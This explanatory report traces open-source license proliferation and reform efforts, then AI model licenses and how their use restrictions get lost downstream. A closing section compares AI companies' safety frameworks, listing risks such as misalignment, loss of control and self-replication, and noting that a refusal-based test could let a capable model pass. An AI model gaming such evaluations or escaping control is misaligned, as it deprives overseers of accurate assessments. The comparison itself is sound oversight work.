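The well-known open-source lawsuits were about violations of a single license, not conflicts between licenses. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the creator of a program for controlling model railroads sued a developer who had used its code in commercial software without following the license. The court confirmed that violating an open-source license can be copyright infringement. The developers of BusyBox, a program licensed under the GPL, sued several companies that sold products containing it without providing the source code. These cases often ended in settlements.

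In both disputes, the defendants had ignored the terms of one license rather than tried to obey two conflicting ones. Most of the documented harm from incompatibility comes from work to avoid conflicts and from code people could not use, so counting lawsuits would greatly understate it. Counting technical conflicts would overstate it, because many never lead to a complaint.

### Did most licenses ever meet?

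The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of licenses. With 58 licenses, there are 1,653 pairs that could conflict (58 × 57 ÷ 2). In *License Committee Report for September 2009*, Wilson (2009), writing from Intel's open-source center, called this a "combinatorial explosion" and complained that proliferation divided a global commons into "silos of incompatibly licensed code".

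The 451 Group, an analyst firm, took the opposite view in *The Myth of Open Source License Proliferation*, a report it announced in *As License Issues Swirl, A New CAOS Report* (2009). The counterargument is that most projects use the same few licenses, so developers never combine most of the 1,653 pairs. Commentator Matt Asay had made the same case a year earlier, in a passage Wheeler quotes. Asay guessed that about 95% of projects used fewer than 5% of the licenses, and called proliferation "a phantom".

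The evidence on usage supports this. In March 2005 Russell Nelson, replying to Fink, said that nine licenses covered 970 of every 1,000 open-source packages. Nine licenses form only 36 pairs, and if Nelson was right, two packages chosen at random would each use one of the nine about 94% of the time. According to figures from Google's DiBona, the GPL, LGPL, BSD, Apache and MIT licenses together accounted for about 93% of use in 2009.

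Because use is concentrated in a few popular licenses, a newcomer can pick one of them, which largely answers the complaint about choosing. The concentration helps less when people combine code, because some of the popular licenses conflict with each other. The codebase with the most conflicts in Black Duck's audit had 2,675, and 77% of its components were under Apache 2.0. Black Duck blamed that license's known conflicts with several others. Which licenses are popular also changes. Linux Today's *New CAOS report on open source licenses, uses*, a summary of the 451 Group's report, described new projects moving from version 2 of the GPL to version 3 and other licenses. Version 3 was a new license, and as it spread, more code conflicted with code under "version 2 only".

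Rare licenses matter more as products grow. If 3% of packages use a license outside the popular nine, a product with 1,180 randomly chosen components would contain about 35 such packages, and somebody would have to read their licenses. Few projects use these licenses, as Asay said, but a large product can hardly avoid them. A shorter list of licenses would have saved companies much of this reading, but it would not have made ZFS easier to distribute with Linux.

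## Which efforts to reduce the number of licenses worked?

The most successful efforts relied on a clause in the license that let one organisation publish new terms and let everyone else adopt them. Asking authors to give up their licenses achieved much less. Developers now use a few licenses for almost everything, but they were already doing so in March 2005, before the OSI changed its rules. None of these efforts therefore explains much of that concentration.

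### The OSI's tiers and tests

In April 2005 the OSI's board announced three tests for new licenses and a plan to class every approved license as preferred, ordinary or deprecated. Vaughan-Nichols reported that the board wanted few enough preferred licenses for developers to keep track of how they interact, and that it expected companies and partisans of particular licenses to give up their "vanity projects".

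The committee assigned to rank licenses started with the tiers "recommended", "non-recommended" and "other", then abandoned them. Its members gave different reasons. According to the Open Source Initiative's 2006 report, the committee concluded that such judgments were a matter of policy for the board. Diane Peters said that different business models needed different licenses. Years later, John Cowan recalled that the committee was supposed to sort licenses into best, okay and bad, but that nobody else was willing to say a license was bad. Another member quotes his account in a mailing-list message (Smith, 2012, *license committee*).

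All three may be true, but Cowan's account best explains why the committee then left the ranking to the board and why the OSI's *License Index* still uses the committee's descriptive categories, such as "popular" and "redundant".

The categories gave newcomers some guidance. In Galli's *Open-Source Licenses Get Categorized, Not Ranked* (2006), Peters says the report encouraged developers to use one of the nine popular licenses. The committee had a good argument for favouring them, which was that people already know what a long-established license requires and a judge may take that shared understanding into account. In January 2013 the OSI rebuilt its license page around the popular group so that visitors saw a short list first (*A revised OSI "Open Source Licenses" page*, 2013).

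The committee also backed a license wizard, a web tool that volunteers at two California universities were building. A user who wanted, say, a copyleft license with an explicit patent grant would get a list of approved licenses that met or almost met those criteria. The committee hoped that people who could find a suitable license would not write their own. Such a tool is hard to design well, because recommending one license offends supporters of the others, while a neutral list leaves newcomers to research every license on it. The OSI later decided not to advise on licenses for particular uses, because that usually takes a lawyer or a specialist.

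The three tests for new licenses were more concrete. A license must not duplicate an existing one, non-lawyers must be able to understand it, and other people must be able to reuse it. To pass the last test, an author puts the names of companies and projects in an attachment, which the next user can edit without changing the terms. This test addressed the largest group in the committee's count, the 24 licenses that only their authors could use.

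It is unclear how much the tests achieved. Smith, a lawyer at Intel who had served on the committee, thought in 2012 that the OSI had added fewer licenses since 2006, but he did not know whether the report was the reason. Some duplicates still passed the test meant to exclude them. Three entries in the License Index have different names but share the identifier of one license, the Zero-Clause BSD.

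### Voluntary retirement

Intel was the first company to retire a license. In March 2005, Smith's *"De-approve" the Intel Open Source License* (2005) asked the OSI to take Intel's license off the approved list, but only for future use, because otherwise Intel and others would have had to relicense old code. About 25 projects on the hosting site SourceForge used the license, and most could have used the plain BSD license. Intel had not used it for about five years, according to *Intel Wants Off Open Source Listing*. Laura Majerus, the OSI's director of legal affairs, welcomed the request but had no procedure for handling it.

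Fink praised Intel in a keynote speech and called on IBM and Sun to do the same, Neowin reported. Sun gave up one license that September, the Sun Industry Standards Source License (SISSL). Majerus's announcement, *Voluntary De-Recommendation of Sun's SISSL* (2005), also listed the Jabber license and old versions of two licenses by Larry Rosen. Sun lost little by this decision. Its office suite, OpenOffice.org, was available under both the SISSL and the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL, and Sun dropped the SISSL, according to the project's notice *license change*. Sun kept the CDDL, which Fink had criticised.

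Smith remarked in 2012 that the committee's report had led few authors to withdraw their licenses. The committee had counted four voluntarily retired licenses, and the License Index lists five. When the PHP project retired its license in May 2026, Ramsey noted in *Voluntary retirement of the PHP License* (2026) that the OSI's website still did not describe how to do so.

When license authors retired a license, it was usually one they no longer needed. Retiring such licenses makes a list tidier but saves little work for a company whose products contain code under licenses still in use.

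### New versions from a license's steward

Many licenses contain a later-version clause, which lets people use code under the terms of any later version of its license. The license's steward can therefore change the terms available to thousands of projects without asking their contributors.

IBM and the Eclipse Foundation used such a clause in April 2009 to merge two of the licenses on the OSI's popular list. IBM made the foundation steward of the Common Public License (CPL), and the foundation declared the Eclipse Public License (EPL) the new version of the CPL. Anyone with CPL code could then switch to the EPL. The Eclipse Foundation's *One Small Step Towards Reducing License Proliferation* (2009) says the two texts differed by about a sentence and a half, mainly over how much of the patent license someone loses by filing a patent lawsuit.

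One technical objection was that the CPL promises each new version a distinguishing version number, and "Eclipse Public License 1.0" is an odd name for the successor to CPL 1.0. The foundation replied that releasing a CPL 1.1 merely to point to the Eclipse license would confuse people more.

The merger took a popular license out of active use, which voluntary retirement had not done, but the old text remained available. The CPL's page was still among the 20 most viewed license pages on the Open Source Initiative's site in 2025, with about 9,000 views, according to its *Top Open Source licenses in 2025*.

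PHP also replaced its two custom licenses with a standard one in 2026. One covered PHP and the other covered its core, the Zend Engine, and neither was compatible with the GPL. The PHP License also restricted the use of the name "PHP" for modified versions, so distributions such as Debian, which patch PHP before passing it on, were unsure whether they complied. Ramsey (2026), who led the change, found that without the terms specific to each organisation, both licenses were effectively the three-clause BSD license. The new version of each therefore uses that license word for word.

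Ramsey needed written consent from the ten members of the PHP Group and from Perforce, the successor to the company behind the Zend Engine. The project also held a six-month discussion and a vote. This was slow, but OpenSSL couldn't rely on consent from so few parties and had to look for nearly 400 contributors.

Stewards have also used new versions to fix incompatibilities. Developers can include Apache 2.0 code in programs under version 3 of the GPL because that version has its own patent terms and allows a list of extra conditions. The combined program must carry the GPL, so an Apache project cannot take GPL code and keep its own license. Projects that had chosen "version 2 or any later version" could include Apache 2.0 code immediately, but "version 2 only" projects still could not.

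Version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License (MPL), from 2012, lets a developer who combines MPL files with GPL code also distribute those files under the GPL, unless their author has opted out with a notice. Code released only under older versions of the MPL does not get this permission automatically, so Mozilla did not override the choices of people who had wanted to keep their code out of GPL programs.

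These revisions made more code compatible but did not shorten the list. The committee counted four superseded licenses in 2006 and the License Index has 15, but most of them are earlier versions of licenses that are still in use. The length of the list matters less than the improved compatibility to someone combining code, but someone who has to read every license in a product has to read each new version too.

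### Wikipedia's move to Creative Commons

Wikipedia began under the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL), which the Free Software Foundation had written for software manuals. Many other projects used the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike license. WIPO's *Wikimedia Licensing Policy Change* (2009) notes that although both are copyleft licenses, they are not interchangeable, so people could not freely mix text from the two. Wikipedia could not ask every author for permission, because anyone can edit it, often without giving a name.

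The solution depended on the later-version clause. The Signpost's *GFDL 1.3* (2008), from Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes how it worked:

1. Wikipedia's notice allowed people to reuse its text under version 1.2 of the GFDL "or any later version".
2. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, negotiated with the Free Software Foundation, which published version 1.3 on November 3, 2008.
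3. The new version let the operators of wikis and similar sites move their content to the Creative Commons license, but only until August 1, 2009.
4. It excluded GFDL text that someone copied into Wikipedia from a non-wiki source after version 1.3 appeared. Otherwise people could have used Wikipedia to change the license of other authors' work.

More than 17,000 registered users voted on the move, and Wikipedia switched in 2009. The change took less than a year and covered far more authors than OpenSSL or LLVM had to contact.

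It also shows how much power a later-version clause gives a steward. People who had contributed under one license found their work available under another, from a different organisation, and those who disliked this could only vote against it. The Free Software Foundation limited that power with the deadline and the exclusion, but the phrase "any later version" did not require it to. The foundation also had to let a major work leave its own license, and a steward more interested in its license's popularity might have refused.

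### Defaults set by platforms and companies

Google tried a stricter approach on Google Code, a site where developers could host projects for free. The site offered only seven licensing options at launch and added version 3 of the GPL a year later. In May 2008, when it hosted nearly 100,000 projects, Google's *Standing Against License Proliferation* (2008) announced that the site would stop offering the MPL to new projects, because only 2.7% of projects used it and community-specific licenses created "islands of code".

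Three months later Google reversed the decision and added the Eclipse license too. Google's *Mozilla and Eclipse Licenses Now Available for Hosting Users* (2008) still called the Eclipse license duplicative but accepted that a large community used it and did not want to use a different one. Firefox extension developers had a similar reason to want the MPL. By 2010 the site accepted every OSI-approved license. Google (2010) said it had made its point and had never liked turning away projects whose licenses were compatible or did something new.

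The restriction did not stop Google Code from growing, but there is little sign that it reduced the number of licenses elsewhere. A developer who needed the Eclipse license could use SourceForge, which accepted all approved licenses.

GitHub, which became the dominant hosting site, made some licenses easier to choose without banning the rest. In July 2013 it launched a guide to licenses and a menu for adding a license to a new project. Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, pointed out in a 2013 review of the license picker that the guide featured three licenses, with the MIT License first, and that GitHub's chief executive had publicly argued for that license. Fontana considered this a political preference. The menu had about ten licenses, and its default was no license.

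GitHub (2015) reported that the share of projects with a license rose sharply when the menu appeared, but that share had stayed around 20% throughout the site's history and was falling overall. Use of the MIT, Apache and GPL licenses rose at the same time, while their relative shares stayed roughly steady. The menu therefore seems to have persuaded some people to add a license, at least for a while, but to have had little effect on which one they picked.

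Better evidence that defaults matter comes from npm, the JavaScript package registry. Its setup command used to fill in the ISC License, a short permissive license, unless the developer typed something else. RedMonk found the ISC License 31 times more common in a dataset of published packages, most of them from npm, than on GitHub. It is hard to think of another reason for such a large gap. But this default popularized a license that does much the same job as the MIT License, rather than reducing the number of licenses.

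Companies' legal departments also set defaults by deciding which licenses their programmers may use. Ramsey became involved with PHP's license in 2020 because one organisation allowed only OSI-approved licenses. The OSI had approved version 3.0 of the PHP License but not the nearly identical version 3.01, so the organisation's developers could not use a PHP debugging tool. The OSI approved version 3.01 that May. Rules like this press authors to seek approval, but a rule that accepts every approved license does not favour the popular ones.

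### How concentrated is license use now?

*The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) is the largest recent count. It covers 131 million public projects, 83% of which had no license. Among the licensed projects, 65% used the MIT License, followed by Apache 2.0 and ISC. The study identified 597 distinct licenses, but the 50 most common covered 98.92% of licensed projects.

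Earlier studies found a much lower proportion without a license, 11% to 21%, because they looked at popular projects or published packages. Many of the unlicensed projects are tiny, and some are probably homework or experiments that nobody meant to share. For anyone who wants to use one of them, the lack of a license is a bigger obstacle than the existence of 597 different licenses.

Earlier counts, including one by DiBona, show what has changed.

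| Year | Sample | Most common licenses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Open-source packages | Nine licenses covered 97% | Russell Nelson of the OSI |
| 2008 | Nearly 100,000 projects on Google Code | GPL 42.6%, Apache 25.8% | Google |
| 2009 | Open-source projects | GPL 47.2%, LGPL 19.6%, BSD 13.2%, Apache 6.6%, MIT 6.1% | DiBona |
| 2015 | Licensed projects on GitHub | MIT 44.7%, GPL version 2 13.0%, Apache 11.2% | GitHub |
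| 2026 | Licensed projects among 131 million | MIT 65% | Jahanshahi and colleagues |

The samples differ too much to show a precise trend, and Google Code's users could choose only from Google's list, but use was highly concentrated throughout. The main change was that the MIT License replaced the GPL as the most common choice. RedMonk estimates that permissive licenses overtook copyleft ones sometime between 2014 and 2017. It also found that source-available licenses, despite the controversy around them, are still too rare to measure reliably.

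License use was already concentrated before the OSI's committee reported, so the committee cannot have caused the concentration. It may have helped to preserve it, but nobody has data on how many licenses people would have written without the committee.

Platform defaults are the most plausible cause of the MIT License's lead. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that only about 8% of projects that had ever used a copyleft license had since changed it. Copyleft's share therefore fell mostly because new projects chose other licenses, and menus and featured licenses influence that choice when a project is created. But GitHub's own figures show no clear shift when its menu appeared, and there are other explanations. GitHub grew out of the community around Rails, a web-programming toolkit, where the MIT License was already popular. Developers also tend to copy the licenses they see, so an early lead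 could grow without any promotion. The npm case shows that a default can make a license common, but not that GitHub's guide did so.

### The OSI's later reviews

The OSI eventually worried that it had discouraged new licenses too much. When it set up its *License List Working Group*, it said that its wish to limit proliferation, its quality standards, and how it chose licenses for review might have kept suitable licenses off the list. People were then unsure whether software under those licenses was open source.

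The popular list still relied on statistics from the committee's time, although the OSI had updated some entries to newer versions. Critics complained that when a list is based only on popularity, newcomers choose from it and keep its licenses popular, so a better license that arrives later has little chance of joining them. The CDDL is still on the list, while the ISC License, now the third most common, is uncategorized.

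In January 2023 the OSI published *The License Review working group asks for community input on its recommendations*, which proposes different requirements for old and new licenses. A license counts as "legacy" if more than twenty projects run by unrelated groups have used it for at least five years, and it only has to meet the Open Source Definition. A new license must also fill a gap, and its author has to compare it with the most similar approved license. This division is sensible because refusing to approve a license that people already use does not remove it from their code.

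The working group said the old categories had been "very beneficial" when the OSI adopted them but were no longer necessary. It wanted to replace them with searchable tags and a "preferred" class, which the OSI would select using adoption data and a quality filter. The proposal revives part of the ranking the board announced in 2005, but without a class of deprecated licenses. The data would keep the list current and the filter would give the OSI some say over quality, though a good new license would still have to become popular before it could be preferred.

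The group did not remove any licenses from the list. It said the OSI would first have to find out who used them and how a change of status would affect those users, and it left that work to a separate group. The board approved the recommendations, according to the OSI's *How the OSI checks if new licenses comply with the Open Source Definition*, and the new review process is in use.

### What the successful efforts had in common

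In the Eclipse, PHP and Wikipedia cases, a few people had the authority to offer new terms for everyone's work because somebody had written a later-version clause into the license or the project's notice years earlier, before anyone knew what it would be needed for. The OSI had no comparable authority over the licenses it approved, and neither did Google.

Each of the three also moved to an existing, widely known license. Eclipse had a large community, the BSD license was decades old, and Creative Commons was already common for text and images. A new compromise license would have added another text to read and more possible conflicts.

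In the efforts that worked, nobody had to give up rights they already had. CPL and PHP users could keep the old terms, and Intel insisted on the same for its retired license. The organisations that had to agree also wanted the change, or at least had little to lose. The OSI's plan for deprecated licenses failed on this point because it asked authors to accept a public judgment against their work and offered them nothing in return.

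A platform can introduce a default license quickly because doing so requires neither a license clause nor anyone's consent. But defaults mainly affect new projects. The Linux kernel's developers chose GPL "version 2 only" long ago, and neither a better license menu nor a new version of the GPL can change the terms of the code they have already written.

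## Are AI model licenses repeating the pattern?

AI model licenses partly repeat the pattern. AI developers have written new licenses for some of the same reasons that software companies did, and most people who choose a license for a model still choose a standard open-source one. But while software licenses cause trouble mainly when a developer cannot obey two of them at once, the bigger problem with model licenses is that people who build on a model often don't carry over its terms.

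### Why models got their own licenses

Programmers write software, but a training process produces a model's weights, so it is unclear whether weights count as expression that copyright protects. SwanLab, which makes tools for AI training, notes this uncertainty in a licensing guide. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a copyright license may grant nothing for the most valuable part of a release. The license would also be harder to enforce, because people wouldn't need permission to use the weights. The developer could still rely on contract law, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

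Some terms in software licenses are also hard to apply to models. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. In the Open Source Initiative webinar *Should we use open source licenses for ML/AI models?*, Microsoft lawyer Mary Hardy discussed how unclear this phrase is for a model. It could mean the weights, the training data or both. Moming Duan, a researcher who designed the ModelGo family of model licenses, complains that software licenses do not mention distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs, so the owner of the existing model may have no control over it.

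Some developers instead wanted to forbid harmful uses, as others had tried to do for ordinary software with ethical licenses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argues that ethical guidelines for AI become legally enforceable if developers write them into licenses, and that this would complement legislation.

### The main kinds of model license

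Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), proposed in 2018, are the best-known licenses with behavioral-use clauses. The OpenRAIL versions let anyone use and share the model, including commercially, except for a list of prohibited uses. License authors can adapt the list, and a web tool helps them assemble a license from ready-made clauses. Early adopters of OpenRAIL included the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

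Company licenses, such as Meta's for Llama 4, often combine a list of forbidden uses with commercial terms. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the model's release must ask Meta for a separate license. Meta also does not license the multimodal Llama 4 models to people or companies based in the European Union, although they may use other companies' products that contain the models. Google's Gemma models came with a prohibited-use policy, and Databricks has its own "Open Model License". Duan points out that other developers cannot reuse the Llama licenses. The same was true of the largest group of software licenses in the OSI committee's 2006 count.

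The third option is an ordinary software license, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT. IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi models use such licenses, which have no behavioral-use clauses.

The lists of forbidden uses resemble each other. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2025) compared their wording by counting shared two-word sequences. It found that some licenses were almost identical and that most overlapped with at least one other by at least 10%, though that is a low threshold. The license from BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, forbids using a model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Llama's policy covers harassment, threats and bullying but does not mention defamation in the same clause, and Gemma's prohibits generating content that facilitates "methods of harassment or bullying". A company that uses all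 three models has to read three separate texts that contain roughly the same restrictions.

Behavioral-use clauses also create conflicts between licenses, as earlier open-source terms did. Duan warns that these clauses may make a license incompatible with version 3 of the GPL, which limits the further restrictions a distributor may add.

### What developers choose on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers the license labels of every model on the site up to April 2025. McDuff and colleagues did a similar survey that year. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* reports a scan from May 2026, when the site had grown considerably.

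| Count | Models | Models with a license | Standard licenses, as a share of licensed models | Licenses with use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, April 2025 | 1.63 million | About 37% | 62.8% (permissive only) | 19.0% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 1.70 million | About 38% | 61.5% (MIT, Apache, BSD and GPL families) | 12.1% |
| RedMonk, May 2026 | About 2.9 million | Just over 30% | Over two-thirds (approved by the OSI) | No total, but OpenRAIL ranks third |

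The two 2025 counts agree closely on standard licenses but not on restrictive ones, so the teams must have defined that category differently. All three counts rely on the labels that developers gave their own models. RedMonk warns that some developers put an Apache label on models they trained using Llama, whose license does not permit this. It also found projects, including some Kimi and Mistral models, under a "Modified MIT License" that it considers neither open source nor MIT. Most of these appear under "Other", but some may be in the open-source total.

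Model licenses are about as concentrated as software licenses. Apache 2.0 is roughly two and a half times as common as MIT, although MIT is more common on GitHub. The company licenses are a small part of the total. The most common obstacle is again the lack of any license.

McDuff and colleagues describe the use of behavioral-use clauses as growing, and in absolute numbers it is. Their earlier paper, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), reported about 40,000 repositories with such licenses at the end of 2023. The 2025 study found them on 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models, or about 78,000. But their share of licensed models fell by almost half, from over 20% at the start of 2024. The two studies may have grouped licenses slightly differently, but most developers who joined the site in between seem to have preferred licenses without such clauses.

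### What the 35.5% figure measures

Jewitt and colleagues also followed licenses from datasets to models and from models to the applications that use them. They reported that in 35.5% of "model-to-application transitions", the application drops restrictive terms by adopting a permissive license. This percentage is a share of transitions, not of applications or models.

The team took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They kept only files whose code loaded the model, rather than mentioning it in a comment, which left 6,999 models and about 136,000 repositories. They counted each model a repository used as a separate link. They could classify both the model's and the repository's license for 362,424 links, and 128,568 of these (35.5%) were conflicts according to their compatibility table.

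In 84.9% of these conflicts, a model with an AI-specific license was used in an application with a permissive license. Most of the others involved models under non-commercial or copyleft licenses. A few did not involve dropping restrictions in favour of a permissive license, so the paper's summary is slightly too broad.

The result depends heavily on the compatibility table. The rate is 3.2% with the European Union's table and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. The paper reasonably argues that those tables were designed for traditional licenses and miss the terms of AI-specific ones. Its own table assumes that an application must include the model's license terms even if the application's code is under another license.

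That assumption is doubtful for many of these applications. Code that loads a model often contains only the model's name and downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. An MIT license on that code doesn't cover the weights, which come under their own license. The audit checked for code that loads models, not for copies of the weights, so it cannot distinguish a developer who redistributed Llama under the wrong license from one whose code only downloads it. The 35.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers break the law.

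It is better evidence that application licenses rarely include the model's terms. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licenses led to applications that also had one, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licenses. Someone who reads only the application's license will almost never learn that the underlying model's license forbids certain uses.

### How a clause gets lost

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give an example of a model whose label omits the terms of the model it came from. MixLoRA is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, which means that its developers trained Llama 2 further on additional data. The clause against harassment would travel like this:

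1. Meta releases Llama 2 under its own license. The use policy forbids using the model to harass, threaten or bully people, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the terms too.
2. MixLoRA's developers fine-tune Llama 2 and label the result Apache 2.0, which has no rule about harassment. The data they used was under a non-commercial license, and the label omits that restriction as well.
3. Suppose another developer wants a model without use restrictions, sees the Apache label, and builds a chat application on MixLoRA. They publish its code under the MIT License.
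4. A company installs the application, checks both labels, and finds no forbidden uses.

The clause is lost at the second step, and the MIT License at the third step only makes the loss harder to notice. Meta's terms may still apply, because MixLoRA's developers could not grant rights they did not have, but the downstream company has no reason to look for those terms. If copyright turns out not to protect weights, Meta's position is even weaker, because the downstream company never agreed to its terms.

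These conflicts can arise without anyone in the chain acting in bad faith. Jewitt and colleagues attribute them to convenience, limited knowledge of licensing and possibly platform defaults. They found that choosing a different license for the application would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they flagged, so a good tool could catch many of these mistakes. But it would have to check the license of every model in the chain, and it would fail if any license label was wrong.

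### Are the clauses useful for safety?

A behavioral-use clause can influence people who read it and want to comply, such as a company whose legal department may steer it away from a forbidden use. It also gives the model's developer grounds to complain or sue after learning of a public violation. The clause does little against somebody who downloads a model to write malware or harass a former partner, because the developer cannot see them do it and they probably would not have obeyed the license anyway.

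Defenders of these clauses concede much of this. McDuff and colleagues (2025) say that tools for tracking whether people follow the terms are "severely lacking", and that courts have not tested the clauses. They suggest building such tools, including public channels for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model even after someone modifies it, and watermarks that trace text or images to the model that produced them. They also want more standard wording, which would make the clauses easier to search for and less confusing. They want the clauses to be optional for developers.

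Better tracking would help with visible misuse, such as a company selling a forbidden service built on a fingerprinted model. It would help much less with private misuse, because a fingerprint can show which model someone has but not how they use it. Duan faced a similar limit with ModelGo and withdrew a copyleft version from the OSI's review, partly because nobody can reliably verify that one model was distilled from another.

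Behavioral-use clauses are therefore a reasonable way to state norms and give developers a legal argument against identifiable companies, but they are a weak defence against severe harm. McDuff and colleagues mention that developers may instead make the model itself bad at dangerous tasks. This safeguard stays with the weights when someone changes the label, although people with the weights can try to remove it.

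### OpenMDW and the OSI

The most prominent attempt at a common model license is OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) says that Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others helped develop it. Version 1.1 followed on May 28, 2026, and the Linux Foundation announced the same day that NVIDIA would use it for future releases in four model families.

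OpenMDW is a short permissive license for everything in a model release, including weights, code, data and documentation. It grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, so a user does not have to know which of them protects the weights. Anyone who redistributes the materials must keep the license and the relevant notices. The license does not restrict what people do with the model's output and has no behavioral-use clauses.

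By the end of August 2026, 12 groups of publishers had released 48 groups of models under OpenMDW, according to the project's own *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026). That is very few compared with the nearly one million licensed models in RedMonk's scan, although NVIDIA's models are widely known. A single company usually controls a model, so model developers can change licenses more easily than software projects with many contributors. Arcee AI announced in a blog post that it was moving its whole Trinity family to OpenMDW, whereas OpenSSL had to find hundreds of contributors to change its license.

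Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 to the OSI on August 13, 2026. In his request for approval, Dolan compares it with the MIT License and Apache 2.0 and argues that neither clearly covers weights, data and output. Researchers had also told the foundation that they struggled to decide which license to apply to each part of a release.

Most of the dispute was about a sentence in OpenMDW 1.1 that ends all of a user's rights if they claim in a lawsuit against anyone that the model materials infringe a patent or a copyright, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them. The Apache License ends only patent rights, and only over patent lawsuits. Duan (2026) objected that a customer who discovered that a cloud provider was storing their text or using it to improve the model might be unable to sue without losing a model their business depended on.

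The storage example seems wrong, because the clause covers only claims that the model materials themselves infringe. The worry about training is more serious, since an author who believes a company trained a model on their books would have to choose between suing over the training and using the model. Dolan replied that the OSI had already approved a comparable term in a license from the library organisation OCLC.

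Duan was content with models under MIT or Apache 2.0, but thought approving "one more open license hurts nothing". The OSI took a similar view of software licenses in its early years and came to regret it. Hardy had asked in the webinar whether licenses written for AI would make proliferation and incompatibility worse. OpenMDW is less likely than most to do so, because it is permissive and anyone can reuse it. But it is another license to read, and developers are already using two versions with different rules on lawsuits. It has no later-version clause, and Dolan acknowledged that a revision would not apply to models already released.

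The OSI says it is no more lenient with AI licenses than with other licenses. It checks them against the Open Source Definition and its Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024. The second definition covers whole AI systems and requires the weights, the training code, and the training data where it can be released. A model can therefore have an OSI-approved license and still not be open source AI in the OSI's sense. Fontana (2026) pointed out during the OpenMDW review that the OSI can also reject a license that meets the definitions if reviewers agree that it does not provide software freedom.

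This process is slow compared with AI releases. Duan first submitted the ModelGo licenses in February 2025 and complained in July 2026 of "continued silence". Smith (2026), replying for the OSI's licensing committee, attributed the delay partly to repeated revisions and said the board would consider two of the licenses on September 24. The OSI was still reviewing OpenMDW at the end of August. In November the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings about the future of the AI definition. RedMonk argues that the term "open source" should not apply to AI at all.

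### Are leading models returning to standard licenses?

The clearest case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released its V3 model in December 2024 under a license with behavioral-use clauses, then released R1 under the MIT License in January 2025. R1 was one of the most widely discussed open-weight models of that year, so many developers got a leading model without restrictions on what they could use it for.

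The return to open-source licenses has been uneven. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues listed Alibaba's Qwen among the model families with open-source licenses, but one of its larger models, Qwen2.5-72B, had a custom license. Google's Gemma still had its prohibited-use policy when they compared license clauses that year.

Other developers have moved in both directions. Stable Diffusion began with behavioral-use clauses, switched to an open-source license and then went back. Dolma's developers replaced a license that restricted use of the training dataset with a standard open-data license, which let them release the OLMo models trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0.

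These changes needed no campaign by the OSI and no vote among contributors. They are also easy to reverse, since a company that releases one model under the MIT license can write its own terms for the next.

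## How much do AI companies' safety frameworks differ?

AI companies' safety frameworks are similar in outline but differ a great deal in detail. Every company that has one promises safeguards for the models it releases. But the companies watch for different dangers, and they sometimes define the same danger so differently that a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

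METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, checking each for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some way of holding the company accountable, and a plan for updating the framework. All except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting a model's release, and a schedule for evaluations each appear in nine frameworks. Only eight set conditions for halting development.

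The least common element, included by seven companies, is full capability elicitation. This means testing that brings out everything a model can do. A company that tests without the tools and prompting tricks an attacker would use may wrongly conclude that its model is below a threshold. Two companies, xAI and the coding startup Magic, set thresholds but don't commit to full elicitation.

Six companies have frameworks with all nine elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, has only four of the elements.

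These counts show whether a company addresses a subject, not how well. For example, METR counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but one of xAI's thresholds is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures refusals rather than knowledge, so a model that knew how to make a biological weapon would pass if it refused often enough.

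Two of the twelve documents METR used are also out of date, because Anthropic has replaced its version 2.2 and Google DeepMind its version 3.0. Anthropic has dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, which weakens one of the eight frameworks with conditions for halting development.

### Which risks each company covers

The table shows the risks that METR found in each framework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

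| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research, autonomy or loss of control | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research | None |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | CBRN | Under investigation | Automated AI research | None |
| Cohere | None | Malware | None | Child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | None | None |
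| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research, misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Automated AI research, self-replication | None |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | None | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | None |
| Naver | Biochemical | None | Loss of control | None |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | None | Manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination |
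| OpenAI | Chemical and biological | Yes | AI self-improvement | None |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | None |

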